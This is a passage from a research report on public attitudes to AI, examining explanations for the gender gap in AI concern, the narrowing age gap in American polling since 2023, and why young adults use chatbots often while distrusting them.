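Russo and colleagues adjusted for use, knowledge and age when they studied positive attitudes to AI, and still found a gender gap. In their model, women score lower than men by 0.75 − 0.15 × anxiety on a five-point scale. The gap is 0.6 points for people with the lowest possible anxiety, about 0.2 at the average level, and zero at an anxiety score of 5. Calm women are therefore less enthusiastic about AI than calm men who use it as much and feel as well informed. The researchers attribute this to an upbringing that presents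 technology as a male domain.

Trends in the United States are harder to explain by familiarity. Women have become almost as likely as men to have tried a chatbot, but the gender gap in expecting AI to benefit the country or society has hardly changed since 2024. If a lack of first-hand experience had produced that gap, it should have narrowed.

Familiarity could still contribute to the gender gap, because trying a chatbot is not the same as knowing it well, and men still use chatbots more often and with more confidence than women. But the gap in daily use is only 7 points. Even if daily users were 30 points less likely than others to be very concerned, that would create a gap in concern of only about 2 points.

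The gender gap also predates today's chatbots. After adjusting for other personal characteristics, *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that men saw significantly less risk than women in AI that diagnoses illness, in driverless cars and in AI generally. Hardly anyone had much experience with such systems then, so differences in familiarity are an unlikely cause.

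Technical training does not seem to close the gap either. In *Artificial intelligence anxiety, digital well-being, and future career concerns*, gender accounted for about 5% of the variation in AI anxiety among engineering and information technology students in Jordan, much the same as among Russo and colleagues' mostly untrained Italian participants. Experience with AI may even increase worry. Uğur and Dursun found that people who used AI were slightly more anxious about it than people who did not, and more afraid of surveillance and misuse.

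Concern may affect use more than use affects concern. Stephany and Duszynski (2026), in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, analysed a British government survey of 9,172 adults from 2023 and 2024. In the survey, 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI at least weekly for personal purposes. The gender gap was 16.8 points among people worried about AI's effect on mental health and 4.7 points among people optimistic about its effect on society.

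Stephany and Duszynski also matched people aged 18 to 35 in the 2023 survey with similar people in the 2024 survey. Where the person in the later survey understood AI better, AI use was much higher among men (46% against 19%) but not significantly higher among women (31% against 18%). Where the later person was more optimistic about AI's effect on society, the significant increase was among women (34% against 14%). Teaching women more about AI might therefore do less to raise their use of it than reducing the harms that worry them.

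The two surveys had different respondents, so they cannot show whether anyone's use changed because their opinion did. The concerns were also weak predictors, since even models that combined them with education, occupation and knowledge of AI scored only 0.61 to 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction. American women took up chatbots between 2024 and 2026 without becoming more hopeful, so concern evidently does not stop people from trying them.

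All three explanations treat men's attitudes as the norm and attribute the gap to something that makes women more worried. The gap could equally arise because men worry too little. In an interview with Rogelberg (2025) about the use of AI at work, Rembrand Koning of Harvard Business School suggested that men may be overconfident that they will receive all of AI's benefits.

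## Social position and concern for others: the white male effect and its rivals

The idea that men may worry too little came up earlier in research on other hazards. In the 1990s, American researchers found that white men rated a wide range of dangers, from nuclear waste to sunbathing, as less serious than everyone else did. If this white male effect extends to AI, social position or group identity may explain part of the gender gap. A competing explanation is that women care more than men about harm to other people.

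### The original finding

The white male effect comes from a telephone survey of 1,512 English-speaking people in the United States in the winter of 1992–93, reported in *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1994). Respondents rated the health risk that each of 25 hazards posed to the American public, from 1 (almost no risk) to 4 (high risk). The hazards included technologies such as nuclear power, habits such as smoking, and environmental conditions such as ozone depletion.

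Across all 25 hazards, white men gave an average rating of 2.8, white women 3.1, nonwhite men 3.1 and nonwhite women 3.3. White men's ratings differed significantly from white women's on every hazard, and from nonwhite men's on 20. Nonwhite men's ratings differed significantly from nonwhite women's only on stress. Flynn and colleagues took this as evidence against biological explanations, which should apply to men and women of every race.

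The evidence that nonwhite men and women agree is weak, however. The survey included only 97 nonwhite men and 117 nonwhite women, and a sample that small can easily miss a real difference. The average ratings of nonwhite men and women differed by 0.2 points, compared with 0.3 points for white men and women.

The effect was especially large for sunbathing, stress and nuclear power plants, and smallest for medical X-rays and computer screens, the only computing hazard on the list.

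### A minority of white men

The best-known claim about the white male effect is that a minority of white men produce it. To find them, Flynn and colleagues ranked the 616 white men by average rating and removed them one at a time, starting with the lowest. After they removed 246 men (40%), the remaining white men had the same average as everyone else in the survey.

This method would have picked out a large minority even if no distinct group existed. Suppose white men's ratings followed a bell curve of the same width as everyone else's, but centered lower. Given the correlation of 0.33 between being a white man and the average rating, the two curves would be about 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of spread) apart. Removing the lowest 44% of white men would then close the gap. The actual figure of 40% therefore fits a difference shared by white men in general about as well as an unusual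 minority.

Some women and nonwhite men also gave low ratings. About 15% of white women, 16% of nonwhite men and 6% of nonwhite women scored below the highest score among the 246 white men.

The 246 men were also more likely than the rest of the sample to have degrees (43% against 26%) and to be conservative (48% against 33%). More of them trusted government and industry to manage technological risks (48% against 31%) and thought the country had gone too far in pushing equal rights (43% against 31%). Half of them opposed letting local residents close a badly run nuclear plant, compared with a quarter of the others.

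Finucane, Slovic and colleagues (2000) ran another national survey for *Gender, race, and perceived risk*. They describe the low-rating group in the original study as 30% of white men, although the original figures give 40%. White men again differed from the other groups, but the pattern across race and gender was more complex than the first survey had suggested. In particular, Asian men saw certain risks much as white men did.

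### Power or identity

Flynn and colleagues suggest that white men see less danger because they "create, manage, control, and benefit from so much of it". Women and nonwhite men have less control over technology, gain less from it and are more vulnerable when it fails. Some of that vulnerability comes from where they live. In the 1992–93 survey, about 66% of nonwhite respondents thought there were serious environmental health problems in their area, compared with 45% of white respondents.

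However, direct measures of social position explain little of the effect. When Flynn and colleagues held constant education, income, political orientation, sense of control over health risks and several other characteristics, the link between being a white man and giving low risk ratings barely weakened, from 0.33 to 0.31. They did not hold trust in institutions constant, so it could still explain part of the effect.

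In *Discrimination, vulnerability, and justice in the face of risk*, Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic (2004) tested the role of vulnerability more directly with a national survey of 1,192 people. Those who felt vulnerable, and who believed that environmental harm falls unfairly on some communities, rated risks higher. But these feelings and beliefs did not fully account for the differences by race and gender.

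The legal scholar Dan Kahan, Braman and colleagues proposed a different explanation in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (2007). They argue that the white male effect comes from identity-protective cognition rather than from gender or race as such. Identity-protective cognition is people's tendency to accept or dismiss claims of danger in whatever way protects their own group's standing. A man whose group earns respect by running industry, for example, has a motive to doubt that industry is dangerous.

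Their evidence is a telephone survey of 1,844 US adults in summer 2004, which measured people's worldviews on two dimensions. Hierarchical people accept differences in rank and traditional roles, while egalitarians reject them. Individualists expect people to fend for themselves, while solidarists want society to look after its members. By these measures, 49% of white men were hierarchical individualists, compared with 31% of white women, 11% of Black women and 8% of Black men.

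The table gives average concern about nuclear power, global warming and pollution, with higher scores meaning more concern. The figures come from a draft, *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* (2005), which the team revised substantially before publication.

| Worldview | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchical individualist | 2.61 | 2.90 | 3.21 | 3.31 |
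| Hierarchical solidarist | 2.80 | 3.07 | 3.33 | 3.27 |
| Egalitarian individualist | 3.10 | 3.28 | 3.25 | 3.30 |
| Egalitarian solidarist | 3.23 | 3.35 | 3.38 | 3.34 |
| All | 2.83 | 3.13 | 3.33 | 3.31 |

Among white respondents, the gender gap is 0.29 points for hierarchical individualists, 0.18 for egalitarian individualists, and 0.12 for egalitarian solidarists. The first two gaps are statistically significant and the third is not. Because the gap persists among egalitarian individualists, the table does not support the claim that it comes entirely from hierarchical white men. In a regression, however, the gender difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for that group separately.

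White women's and white men's different mixes of worldviews explain about a fifth of the gap between them. If white women had the same mix as white men, their average would fall only from 3.13 to about 3.07. The identity-protective cognition explanation depends instead on women and men with the same worldview reacting differently because they earn respect in different roles.

The strongest evidence that identity explains the effect better than power does is that hierarchical people, who worried least about pollution and guns, were more likely than egalitarians to agree that women who have abortions put their health in danger. Among white hierarchical solidarists, women scored 3.03 and men 2.77. Kahan and colleagues had predicted this because, they argued, abortion challenges the status that hierarchical women gain from motherhood. If power simply made people feel safe, hierarchical people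 should have dismissed this risk too. But white men still had the lowest average score of any group on the abortion question, so a more general cause may also contribute.

### White men and AI

If power and trust explain the white male effect, and the effect extends to AI, white adults should see less danger in AI than other adults do, and the gender gap should be small among nonwhite adults.

Identity-protective cognition gives a less definite prediction, because it depends on what AI represents to people. Hierarchical and individualistic white men should dismiss AI's risks if they take criticism of AI as an attack on business and engineering, but should see more danger in AI if they think it threatens their own authority or livelihood. A researcher would have to establish which view these men hold before measuring their concern, because otherwise the theory could explain either result.

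No published study appears to have tested these predictions by comparing attitudes to AI among women and men of different races and worldviews. The closest evidence comes from *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), an analysis of American attitudes. Women were more concerned than men, more opposed to developing AI, and more likely to think its risks outweigh its benefits. Being white, Republican or Democrat was unrelated to any of these attitudes. The study treats trust as a key influence, so its analysis may hide a racial difference that works through trust. It also reports the effects of gender and race separately, so it cannot show whether white men differ from other groups.

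*From tools to thieves* (2025), which asked people for metaphors describing AI, found a racial difference opposite to the one the power explanation predicts. Nonwhite participants, especially Black participants, trusted AI more than white participants did and were more willing to adopt it. They also saw it as warmer and more competent, and more often compared it to a genie or a god. This surprised the researchers because AI systems often work less well for nonwhite users. Men also saw AI as warmer and more competent than women did, so the study found the usual gender difference but not the usual racial one.

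National polling also counts against the racial part of the white male effect. In the February 2026 survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 43% of white adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society, the highest share of any racial group. When people who were not sure are excluded, the gap between white adults and Black and Hispanic adults shrinks to 5 or 6 points, which could be due to chance, but there is still no sign that white adults are less worried.

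White men could still be less negative than other men, but only if the other groups followed an unlikely pattern. About six in ten US adults are white. For white men even to match the 36% of all men who expect a negative effect, about 50% of white women and 33% of other women would have to expect one. The gender gap among white adults would then be twice the national gap, and among other adults, women would be slightly less negative than men.

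The racial pattern may not carry over to AI, partly because the two sets of risks differ in how much they depend on where someone lives. Many hazards in the original survey, such as chemical pollution, harm some neighbourhoods more than others, which gives residents there more reason to worry. Location matters much less for many of the harms people fear from AI, such as false information or lost privacy.

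Evidence from 2021 counts against the worldview prediction that conservatives see less risk in AI. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* found that, after adjustment for personal characteristics, more conservative people saw more risk in driverless cars and in AI that diagnoses illness. The relationship was in the same direction for AI in general but was not statistically significant. Results were similar for social and fiscal conservatism. Men in the study saw less risk than women, but this gap is unlikely to come from conservatives dismissing AI's dangers.

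Conservatism is only a rough substitute for the worldviews that Kahan and colleagues measured. AI's political associations have also changed since 2021, and Democrats are now more worried than Republicans. If identity-protective cognition explains the gender gap today, the gap should be wider among Republicans than among Democrats, particularly among white adults. Pollsters could check this with data from interviews they have already done.

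### Concern for other people

Women may also worry more about AI because they give more weight to harm to others. Stephany and Duszynski cite earlier research in which women scored higher on social compassion and concern for equality, and suggest that these concerns help explain why women use generative AI less.

Kahan and colleagues reject the related idea that women's role as caregivers explains the gender gap in concern about other hazards. Black men rated the risk from those hazards about as high as women did, and there is no reason to think Black men are more caring than white men. This objection is weaker for AI, because Black adults do not appear to worry more about it than white adults do.

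Stephany and Duszynski built an index based on whether people named harms from AI to mental health, the climate, data privacy and jobs. The index runs from 0 for none of these harms to 1 for all four, and averages about 0.20. They then used random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict how often people used generative AI. The models' inputs included the index, digital literacy, education and occupation.

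The index accounted for 9% to 20% of what the models relied on to make their predictions. Among adults aged 18 to 35, it was the second most important predictor for women and the fifth for men. Among those aged 36 to 50, it was the most important predictor for both.

An early version of the study wrongly described a similar range, 9% to 18%, as the share of variation in use that the index explains. These percentages measure only how heavily the models relied on the index compared with the other predictors. They are not shares of the gender gap either. Stephany and Duszynski fitted separate models for women and men, so no model shows how much of the gap would remain if both were equally concerned.

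Their appendix allows a more direct check. The table's columns on who named each harm are calculated from the number of people who named it in 2024 and the proportion of them who were women. The last two columns give the share using generative AI for personal purposes at least weekly.

| Harm | Women naming it (%) | Men naming it (%) | Weekly use, women who named it (%) | Weekly use, men who named it (%) |
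| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mental health | 11 | 9 | 13.9 | 33.4 |
| Climate | 8 | 9 | 18.7 | 27.8 |
| Data privacy | 23 | 26 | 11.8 | 21.0 |
| Jobs | 40 | 36 | 11.9 | 18.7 |
| All respondents | – | – | 14.7 | 20.4 |

Women and men both average about 0.20 on the index. Women more often named mental health and jobs, while men more often named privacy and climate. Men also named bias more often (about 15%, against 12% of women), though it is not in the index. Climate damage and bias are among the harms that most clearly fall on other people, so these answers give little support to the idea that women think of others more.

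Among people worried about mental health, the gap in AI use between men and women was 19.5 points in the study's revised figures, compared with 16.8 in its first version. The gap is wide because men who named mental health used AI far more than other men, while women who named it used AI almost as often as women in general. The first version instead attributed such gaps to lower use by worried women. Heavy use may have made the men more aware of the problem.

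Use was noticeably lower only among women who named privacy or jobs, and the difference was about 3 points. Men who named jobs also used AI slightly less than other men. Concern about these four harms therefore seems to explain little of the gap in use.

The study examines how people's existing worries relate to their use of AI, so it cannot explain why women worry more. Its yes-or-no answers also don't measure how strong a concern is. A woman and a man may both name job losses, but she may care much more about the people who lose their jobs. American polls find a large gender gap in the strength of concern, so this version of the explanation remains possible.

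### How to tell the explanations apart

The six explanations of the gender gap differ in when they expect women and men to agree.

| Explanation | The gap should shrink when | Evidence on AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk aversion | The outcome is certain | Women and men agree when a net gain in jobs is certain |
| Job exposure | People do equally exposed work | A gap remains at similar levels of exposure |
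| Familiarity | People use and understand AI equally | One small survey fits, but the US gap persisted as chatbot use converged |
| Power and trust | People have similar standing and trust | White adults are no less worried than others |
| Identity-protective cognition | People hold egalitarian views | Conservatives saw more risk in 2021, not less |
| Concern for others | Nobody else would suffer the harm | British women and men named social harms about equally often |

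Risk aversion has the best support because it is the only explanation with experimental evidence, but that evidence also fits concern for others. In Borwein and colleagues' experiment, someone who dislikes gambles and someone who worries about other people's jobs would both find a guaranteed net gain in jobs easier to accept than an uncertain one.

Researchers could separate risk aversion from concern for others by telling participants that a company's use of AI will definitely eliminate 100 jobs and lower prices for its customers. If risk aversion alone explains the gender gap, women and men should support the plan equally, because its outcome is certain. Women should support it less than men if they care more about harm to others.

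An experiment that varied whose jobs disappear would test whether job exposure explains women's greater opposition. If it does, the gender gap should shrink when the jobs are in an occupation far from women's own, unless women are also concerned for strangers. A sample with enough women and men of each race and worldview could show whether the gap is confined to white adults, as the original white male effect implies, or to people with hierarchical views, as identity-protective cognition predicts.

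## How young Americans became as worried as older ones

The gap between women and men has changed little since 2021, but the gap between young and old has almost closed. Pew Research Center has asked the concerned-or-excited question six times, and McClain and Park give the results by age. The table shows the percentage of each age group who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

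| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | Gap between oldest and youngest (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 | 12 |
| 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 | 16 |
| 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 | 19 |
| 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 | 20 |
| 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 | 9 |
| 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 | 4 |

In every survey up to 2025, each age group was more concerned than the next younger one. This pattern no longer held in June 2026, when a majority of adults under 30 felt more concerned than excited for the first time.

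The gap in concern between adults under 30 and those 65 and over fell from 19 points in 2023 to 4 in 2026, mostly because concern rose by 13 points among the younger group. Concern fell by 2 points among the older group. The June 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents, too few to rule out chance as the explanation for the 4-point gap.

People aged 50 to 64 are now the least concerned group. Their figure has dropped in three surveys in a row, from 59% to 47%, too large and steady a fall to dismiss as sampling error. But they have not become more hopeful about work. The share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs went from 69% in 2024 to 72% in 2026.

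Young people also lost their enthusiasm later than older people did. The share of adults 65 and over who felt more excited than concerned fell from 10% in 2022 to 4% in 2023 and has stayed there. Among adults under 30, it was 25% in 2021, held at 17% to 19% from 2022 to 2024, and then fell to 14% and then 11%. Young adults are still more likely than the oldest to be excited. The share concerned minus the share excited is 44 points for the youngest group and 55 for the oldest, a gap of 11 points, down from 26 in 2021.

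### Age, period and cohort effects

Differences between age groups can arise in three ways. An age effect occurs when people's views change as they grow older. A period effect occurs when events change the views of everyone alive at the time. A cohort effect occurs when people born in different years hold different views throughout their lives.

These effects are hard to separate because, as *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (2019) points out, a person's age cannot vary while the survey year and birth year stay the same. In 2021, for example, the oldest adults were 12 points more concerned than the youngest. People may worry more as they age, or people born in the 1940s may always have been warier of new technology than people born in the 1990s. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

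Repeating the survey does not fully solve the problem. Suppose the average members of the two groups are 50 years apart, so that each year of difference accounts for about 0.24 points of the gap. If ageing causes the gap, each age group's figure should stay the same from one survey to the next. If birth year causes it, each figure should fall by 0.24 points a year as people born later move into the group. But if events also raise everyone's concern by 0.24 points a year, the two changes cancel out and the figures stay the same, just as they would if ageing caused the gap.

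The ambiguity applies only to steady trends. *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019) explains that researchers need extra assumptions to separate the straight-line parts of the age, period and cohort effects, but can estimate departures from a straight line without them. Pew's figures contain some large departures, which rule out several explanations.

Concern among adults under 30 rose from 31% to 55% across the surveys. Ageing alone cannot explain this rise, because if concern depended only on age, adults under 30 would have given much the same answers in every survey.

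Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT came into wide use, concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group. A period effect, meaning something that affects people of all ages at about the same time, explains this part of the table well. But a period effect that is equal for everyone cannot explain the changes between 2023 and 2026, when concern rose by 13 points among the youngest adults and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64.

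New adults also join the under-30 group too slowly to explain the change. The group spans 12 years of age, so about a sixth of it is replaced every two years. In 2024, 39% of the group were more concerned than excited. If those who stayed in the group had kept their views and every newcomer had been more concerned than excited, the figure for 2026 would have been about 49%. It was 55%, so many young people must have changed their minds. This assumes that the people who turned 30 were as worried as the rest of the group, but they would have had to be far less worried to change the conclusion.

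The same reasoning applies to people aged 50 to 64. Every three years, people from a less concerned age group replace a fifth of them. If nobody had changed their mind after 2023, the figure would have fallen by about 2 points instead of 12.

Steady effects of age and birth year do not explain the change in combination either. The youngest and oldest groups differ by the same amount in average age and average birth year in every survey, so these effects would produce the same gap every time, but the gap shrank from 20 points to 4 in two years.

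The remaining explanation is that events since 2024 have affected young adults differently from older ones. Statisticians call this an interaction between age and period. *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model* argues that cohort effects are best understood as interactions of this kind, because it makes little sense to assume that age, events and birth year each add a separate amount to people's views.

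We don't yet know whether young adults' new worry will last as they age. If it comes from their stage of life, for example from looking for a first job, it should fade as they settle into careers, and the next group of 20-year-olds should be just as worried. If it is specific to their generation, concern among people aged 30 to 49 should rise over the next decade as these young adults enter that age group.

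Pollsters could test this more precisely by publishing results for each year of age. *Using smoothing splines to resolve the curvature identifiability problem in age-period-cohort models* (2021) describes how people born at the same time move along a diagonal in a table of ages by survey years. Pew's age groups each cover at least 12 years and its surveys are about a year apart, so no generation moves as a whole from one age group to the next between surveys.

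### Older people's uncertainty

Young adults are now the age group most likely to expect AI to harm both society and themselves. Most of the gap between them and the oldest adults on personal harm exists because the oldest adults answer "not sure" more often. The table shows how people surveyed by Gottfried and colleagues in February 2026 expected AI to affect them personally over the next 20 years. The last column excludes people who gave no opinion.

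| Age | Negative (%) | Positive (%) | Equally positive and negative (%) | Not sure (%) | Negative, among those with an opinion (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 37 | 20 | 30 | 12 | 43 |
| 30–49 | 30 | 26 | 26 | 17 | 37 |
| 50–64 | 28 | 24 | 28 | 19 | 35 |
| 65 and over | 28 | 17 | 23 | 29 | 41 |

Among people with an opinion, the youngest and oldest adults gave almost the same answers. Both were somewhat more negative than people in the middle age groups. The June figures on concern show a similar pattern.

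Older people are much less hesitant to say how they feel about AI than to predict its effects. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, only 5% of the Silent Generation (people born between 1928 and 1945) gave no answer when asked how concerned they were about AI. But 30% gave no opinion on whether AI would do more good or more harm in their daily lives, compared with 9% of Generation Z (born between 1997 and 2008).

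Having heard less about AI explains only part of this uncertainty. In the February survey, 36% of adults 65 and over had heard a lot about AI, compared with 61% of adults under 30, and people who had heard less were more often unsure. The share who were "not sure" how AI would affect them personally was 17 points higher in the oldest group than in the youngest, but differences in how much they had heard account for only about 4 of those points.

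The 20-year horizon may explain some of the rest, since a 75-year-old has little reason to have a view about life with AI at 95. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in the summer of 2026 about AI's impact on the country over 10 years, only 12% of adults 65 and over were unsure, compared with 9% of those under 30. The two surveys also differ in other ways, so this comparison is just suggestive.

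Young people are more pessimistic than older people about AI's effect on the country, and differences in uncertainty do not explain the gap. In Annenberg's summer survey, 47% of adults under 30 expected a negative impact, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. The gap is still about 17 points when people who were unsure are excluded. Adults under 30 were also about twice as likely to expect a "very negative" impact (30% against 14%).

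Older adults are especially hopeful about medicine. In Annenberg's survey of February and March, 63% of people 65 and over expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research and discoveries, compared with 43% of adults under 30. Few in either group were unsure (11% and 13%), so uncertainty explains little of the gap.

### Other American polls

Polling by Gallup and Bentley University confirms that young people's views changed, and at about the same time as in Pew's surveys. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults aged 18 to 29 who thought AI did more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Pew also found that concern among young adults dipped slightly in 2024 before rising sharply.

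Young adults in Gallup's surveys also went from being less negative about AI than adults in general to being more negative. In 2023, 30% of them thought AI did more harm than good, compared with 40% of all adults. By 2026 the figures were 47% and 39%. The share of young adults with this view rose 11 points in the final year, the largest rise in any age group.

Between 2025 and 2026, the share of young adults who expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs also rose, from 62% to 75%, and the share who did not trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41%.

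Other polls asked these questions too recently to show a trend, but most find that young people are at least as worried as their elders:

- In Quinnipiac University's March poll, 78% of Generation Z and 82% of baby boomers (born between 1946 and 1964) were very or somewhat concerned about AI. Generation Z was more likely to expect fewer job opportunities (81% against 66%).
- The same poll found a wide gap on military uses. Generation Z opposed letting AI select targets by 69% to 24%, while the Silent Generation supported it by 47% to 32%.
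- In an April 2026 poll of registered voters by Fox News, more people under 30 thought AI hurt than helped in every area the poll covered. These areas included American competitiveness, the only one in which voters as a whole thought AI helped more than it hurt.

In two polls from May 2026, however, young adults were more optimistic than older ones about AI's effect on the economy. YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) found that 45% of adults under 30 thought AI was likely to bring economic gains for everyone, compared with less than a third of people 45 and over. In the CBS News survey, young adults were slightly less likely than older ones to expect job losses.

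Both polls used YouGov's opt-in panel, and opt-in surveys are least accurate for young adults, so they are weak evidence against the polls above. People can also be hopeful about the economy but worried for themselves. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* reports that in the first of these polls, 60% of adults under 30 were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs they relied on, compared with 51% of all adults.

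### Other countries and older research

Outside the United States, older people were still more worried about AI than younger ones in most countries that Pew Research Center surveyed in early 2025. *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries. In 18 of them, adults aged 50 and over were more likely than those under 35 to be mainly concerned, according to New Space Economy. The gap in Greece was 41 points (59% against 18%).

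Those interviews ended in April 2025, before most of the change among young Americans appeared in Pew's surveys. Attitudes elsewhere may have changed since then. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes a later survey of 37 countries that found growing concern in some of them.

In spring 2026, a European Commission survey of 18 EU member states found that fear of losing jobs to AI was highest among younger, poorer and less educated people, according to *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (Stan, 2026). Stan sees the same pattern in Europe as in the United States. But a single survey about jobs cannot show that young Europeans have changed their minds, or that they worry more than older people about AI in general.

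Academic papers still describe older people as more worried. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) lists older adults among those who report more apprehension about AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, concludes that younger people are generally more accepting of AI. The studies it cites for this come from Britain, Australia and Serbia and date from 2018 to 2022.

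That conclusion matched American opinion at the time. It may still be correct if acceptance means willingness to use AI, as Biały and colleagues define it, because young Americans remain far more willing to use AI than older ones. In February 2026, 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those 65 and over.

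## Why many young people use AI often and distrust it

Among American adults, those under 30 are the most likely both to use AI chatbots and to expect AI to have a negative effect on society. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues found in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) that 66% of this age group used chatbots in February 2026 and 48% expected a negative effect.

A group may use AI often and distrust it for several reasons. Its members may value AI for some purposes and fear it for others. They may disapprove of AI but use it anyway. Or the group may be split between enthusiasts who use AI and opponents who avoid it.

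### Users and non-users

A July 2026 Novara Media article about the February survey was headlined *People Who Use AI More Also Dislike It Most, Study Reveals* (Sheera, 2026). The headline is about individuals, but the evidence compares age groups. Young adults use AI more than older adults and are more negative about it, but the young adults who use AI may not be more negative than those who don't. Inferring something about individuals from differences between groups is called the ecological fallacy.

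The table shows how users can be less negative than non-users at every age, even though the age group with the most users is the most negative. The figures for chatbot use and for each whole group come from the February survey, but those for users and non-users are invented.

| Age | Use chatbots (%) | Users who are negative (%, invented) | Non-users who are negative (%, invented) | Whole group negative (%) |
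| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 66 | 44 | 56 | 48 |
| 65 and over | 23 | 25 | 38 | 35 |

Among the young, 66% use chatbots, and 44% of users and 56% of non-users are negative, so about 48% of the whole group is negative. Among the oldest, 23% use chatbots, and 25% of users and 38% of non-users are negative, so the total is about 35%. In each group, the share who are negative is 12 or 13 percentage points lower among users than among non-users. The young are more negative overall because both their users and their non-users are more negative than those in the oldest group. If only 23% of the young used chatbots and nothing else changed, 53% of them would be negative instead of 48%.

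Ignoring age would also hide most of the difference between users and non-users. If the two age groups were the same size and a pollster combined them, 39% of users and 44% of non-users would be negative, a gap of about 4 points before rounding.

Surveys find that people who use AI are more positive about it. For *The AI Paradox* (2026), the polling firm Gallup asked people aged 14 to 29 whether they agreed with statements such as "Artificial intelligence makes me anxious". The Walton Family Foundation, a charity, and the investment firm GSV Ventures commissioned the survey. It reached 1,572 people between 24 February and 4 March 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026).

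The next table shows the percentage who agreed that AI gave them each feeling. The middle row is an estimate calculated from the overall results and the other two rows.

| Use of AI | Share of sample (%) | Curious | Excited | Hopeful | Anxious | Angry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daily | 22 | 69 | 44 | 38 | 28 | 18 |
| Weekly to every few months | 60 | 48 | 20 | 16 | 41 | 27 |
| Never | 19 | 28 | 4 | 2 | 60 | 59 |
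| Everyone | 100 | 49 | 22 | 18 | 42 | 31 |

In Britain, too, regular users worry less, though attitudes may affect use as well as the reverse.

Changes over time suggest that using AI regularly does little to keep young people enthusiastic about it. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of daily users who felt excited fell from 62% to 44%, and the share who felt hopeful fell by 11 points. Walton Family Foundation's *Gen Z Resentment Toward AI Grows as Adoption Stagnates* (2026) reports that weekly use rose four points, to 51%, which Gallup treats as no real change.

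Across the whole sample, excitement fell from 36% to 22% and hopefulness from 27% to 18%, while anger rose from 22% to 31%. Anxiety stayed at about 40%. Young people therefore seem to have become more disappointed and resentful without becoming more anxious.

### Mixed feelings, reluctant use and division

In the February results, 66% of young adults use chatbots and 48% expect harm to society, so at least 14% do both (66 + 48 − 100). That is about a fifth of young users. The true share is almost certainly higher, because it would be 14% only if every non-user expected harm, and in Gallup's survey four in ten non-users were not even anxious.

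In Gallup's survey, most young people who are angry about AI also use it, though many do so only occasionally. People who never use AI are much more likely to be angry than daily users, but they are less than a fifth of the sample. Of every 31 angry respondents, about 11 never use AI and 20 use it at least once every few months.

Some young people use chatbots even though they think chatbots harm them. In the February survey, 20% of adults under 30 thought chatbots hurt their own creativity and 25% thought they helped it. Only users could give these answers, so about 30% of young users think chatbots hurt their creativity. That share is about 23% among users aged 30 to 49, 17% among those aged 50 to 64, and 9% among those 65 and over.

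People can reasonably use AI while disapproving of it. A student who fears that AI will fill the internet with false information cannot prevent this by writing an essay unaided. The student would bear all the disadvantages of not using AI, and the benefit to everyone else would be too small to notice. Many people who worry about climate change drive to work for the same reason.

Mixed feelings are probably more common than outright disapproval among users. In Gallup's survey, 56% agreed that AI helps people work faster and 80% thought it likely that AI would make learning harder, so at least 36% believed both. The question about learning probably inflated the 80%, because it asked about AI "designed to mainly complete tasks faster" and offered no neutral answer.

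Young people also trust AI much more for some tasks than for others. The *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025), from Harvard Kennedy School's Institute of Politics, surveyed 2,040 people aged 18 to 29 in November 2025. About half trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to help with work or school assignments (52%) or to tutor them (48%). Only 25% trusted it for medical advice and 18% for mental health support.

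Young adults' use of chatbots closely matches this pattern. In the February survey, 27% used them for medical advice and 20% for emotional support. The two surveys had different respondents, so they cannot show that the people who trust AI for a task are the ones who use it for that task. But the similar percentages suggest that much of the apparent contradiction between use and distrust comes from treating trust in AI as a single attitude. A person can trust a chatbot to check an essay, refuse to discuss a breakup with it, and expect AI to be bad for the country.

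Many young people also use AI less often than the 66% figure might suggest, because it includes anyone who ever uses a chatbot. Only 31% of adults under 30 use one daily. When Harvard IOP's *Survey of Young Americans' Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2025) asked whether people "regularly" used generative AI, 35% said yes and 63% said no.

Axios' later *Youth poll* (2026) is compatible with the growing anger in Gallup's survey, although 71% of its respondents were at least as comfortable with AI as a year earlier. The research firm Generation Lab surveyed 1,075 people aged 18 to 34 for the poll in late July and early August 2026. The 71% includes anyone whose feelings had not changed, even people who were uncomfortable in both years. Up to 29% could have become less comfortable, so anger could still have risen by nine points.

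### Fear for first jobs

Young adults have more reason than most to fear that AI will take jobs, because many of them have yet to start a career and employers can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone.

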